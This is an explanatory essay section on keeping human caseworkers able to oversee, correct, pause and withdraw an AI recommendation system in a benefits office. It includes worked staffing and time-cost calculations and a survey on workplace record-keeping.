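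Protected practice means giving staff time to do the work without AI so that they keep their skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, for much the same reason. Caseworkers could decide the 16 randomly chosen claims from scratch before seeing the system's recommendations. This would give them practice on ordinary claims and give the office a more independent check on the system. At 20 minutes a claim instead of 6, it would take an extra 224 minutes a day. For AI oversight, this is only a proposal. A manager would have to protect the time, because a busy office would probably cancel the practice first.

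Adding reviewers is simpler. With 120 flagged claims a day, a third reviewer would bring occupancy down to 92%, and a fourth to 69%, though these figures are calculated rather than measured in a staffing trial. The added salaries may use up much of what the system was supposed to save. More staff would relieve the time pressure, but they wouldn't make errors easier to recognise or the work less repetitive.

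### Getting reports to the people who can fix the system

Each of these remedies works better if the organisation learns from its reviewers. When caseworkers override a recommendation or work around it, they could record what was wrong, what they did and how long it took. Each week, someone would group the records by cause and send recurring faults to a named person with the budget and authority to fix them. That person would have to reply to the caseworkers by a set date, even if only to explain why nothing would change. Staff would still need to adapt to unusual claims, but the custody error would reach a developer. Duke's monthly Sepsis Watch committee does something similar, though it is a workplace example and not a controlled test.

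Caseworkers will report workarounds only if it is safe to do so, which is one reason legal protection for overriding the system matters. The main objection to keeping records of workarounds is also about safety. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that when organisations make work easier to record, they change the work itself, an effect they call accountability capture. People may start doing what looks good in the record, and managers may use the record to watch them.

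In a survey of 100 professionals in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23% said employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it. One respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling", and another described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets, then changed it back after the audit.

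However, 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of that group thought the changes were positive. The respondents had a background in software development, and some may have run the systems that recorded other people. The survey also covered record-keeping in general, so it can't show how often logs of overrides lead to surveillance. It is still good evidence that managers use records for more than fixing software.

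The benefits office could reduce the risk by keeping fault reports separate from claimants' files. A claimant's file needs the name of the person who decided, but a fault report needs only the type of claim, the error and the time it took to correct. Managers could keep names out of the fault reports and agree not to use the reports in performance reviews. In a team of two, though, everyone may know who wrote a report.

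Recording also takes time. At 92% occupancy, the reviewers have a combined hour to spare each day. If 20 claims a day each needed a one-minute note, the notes would take up a third of that hour. The office could limit this by asking for a note only when the reviewer does not follow the recommendation.

### Suspending or withdrawing a system

Some faults can't wait for a weekly report. The AI Act will require employers to suspend a high-risk system that presents a serious risk, but an employer still has to decide who can suspend it. Toyota has long let assembly workers stop the production line when they see a problem. A benefits office could let any caseworker pause recommendations for one type of claim, and require a named manager to decide within a day whether to resume them. The manager should not be someone whose targets depend on the system's savings. This proposal would give staff a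 power that Robodebt's compliance officers lacked.

The office must be able to work without any part of the system it pauses. If a manual decision takes 20 minutes, deciding all 400 daily claims manually would take 8,000 minutes, but ten caseworkers have only 3,600 minutes a day. Pausing the system only for 20 custody claims would require at most 400 minutes of manual work. The right to suspend the whole system is therefore of little use unless the office has extra staff available or can let claims wait.

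If a fault persists, the office should consider withdrawing the system. Bartolucci and Vivo give a simple test. An AI system saves staff time only if

review time + (chance that an error gets through × time to put it right) < time to do the task by hand

Suppose deciding a claim by hand takes 20 minutes. Ordinary claims take 6 minutes each to review, and 2% go through with an error that later takes 90 minutes to fix. The average is 6 + 0.02 × 90 = 7.8 minutes, far less than 20. Custody claims might take 12 minutes each to review, with errors getting through in 10% of cases. Their average is 12 + 0.10 × 90 = 21 minutes, so the office would save time by deciding custody claims by hand and keeping the system for the rest.

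A system can pass this test and still make people wait longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI. Most AI-assisted tasks take only half an hour, but a few come back with errors that take much longer to fix and delay every task behind them. If the team would be busy half the time without AI, their formula gives an average wait before work on a task begins of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time, because a busy team benefits more from the lower average.

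The test is purely theoretical, and it counts staff time but not harm to claimants. An AI system that saves no time may still be worth keeping if it makes fewer serious errors than people do. An office should also count the time it spends fixing mistakes in manual decisions, and it should repeat the test after a major update, since developers may have fixed the fault.

In a similar case from a real workplace, UC Davis Health decided not to adopt the BioButton sensor after piloting it. Withdrawing a system is harder once the staff who knew the old process have left or lost practice. An employer can keep the option open by running the manual process alongside the new system during a trial, although it then has to pay for both.
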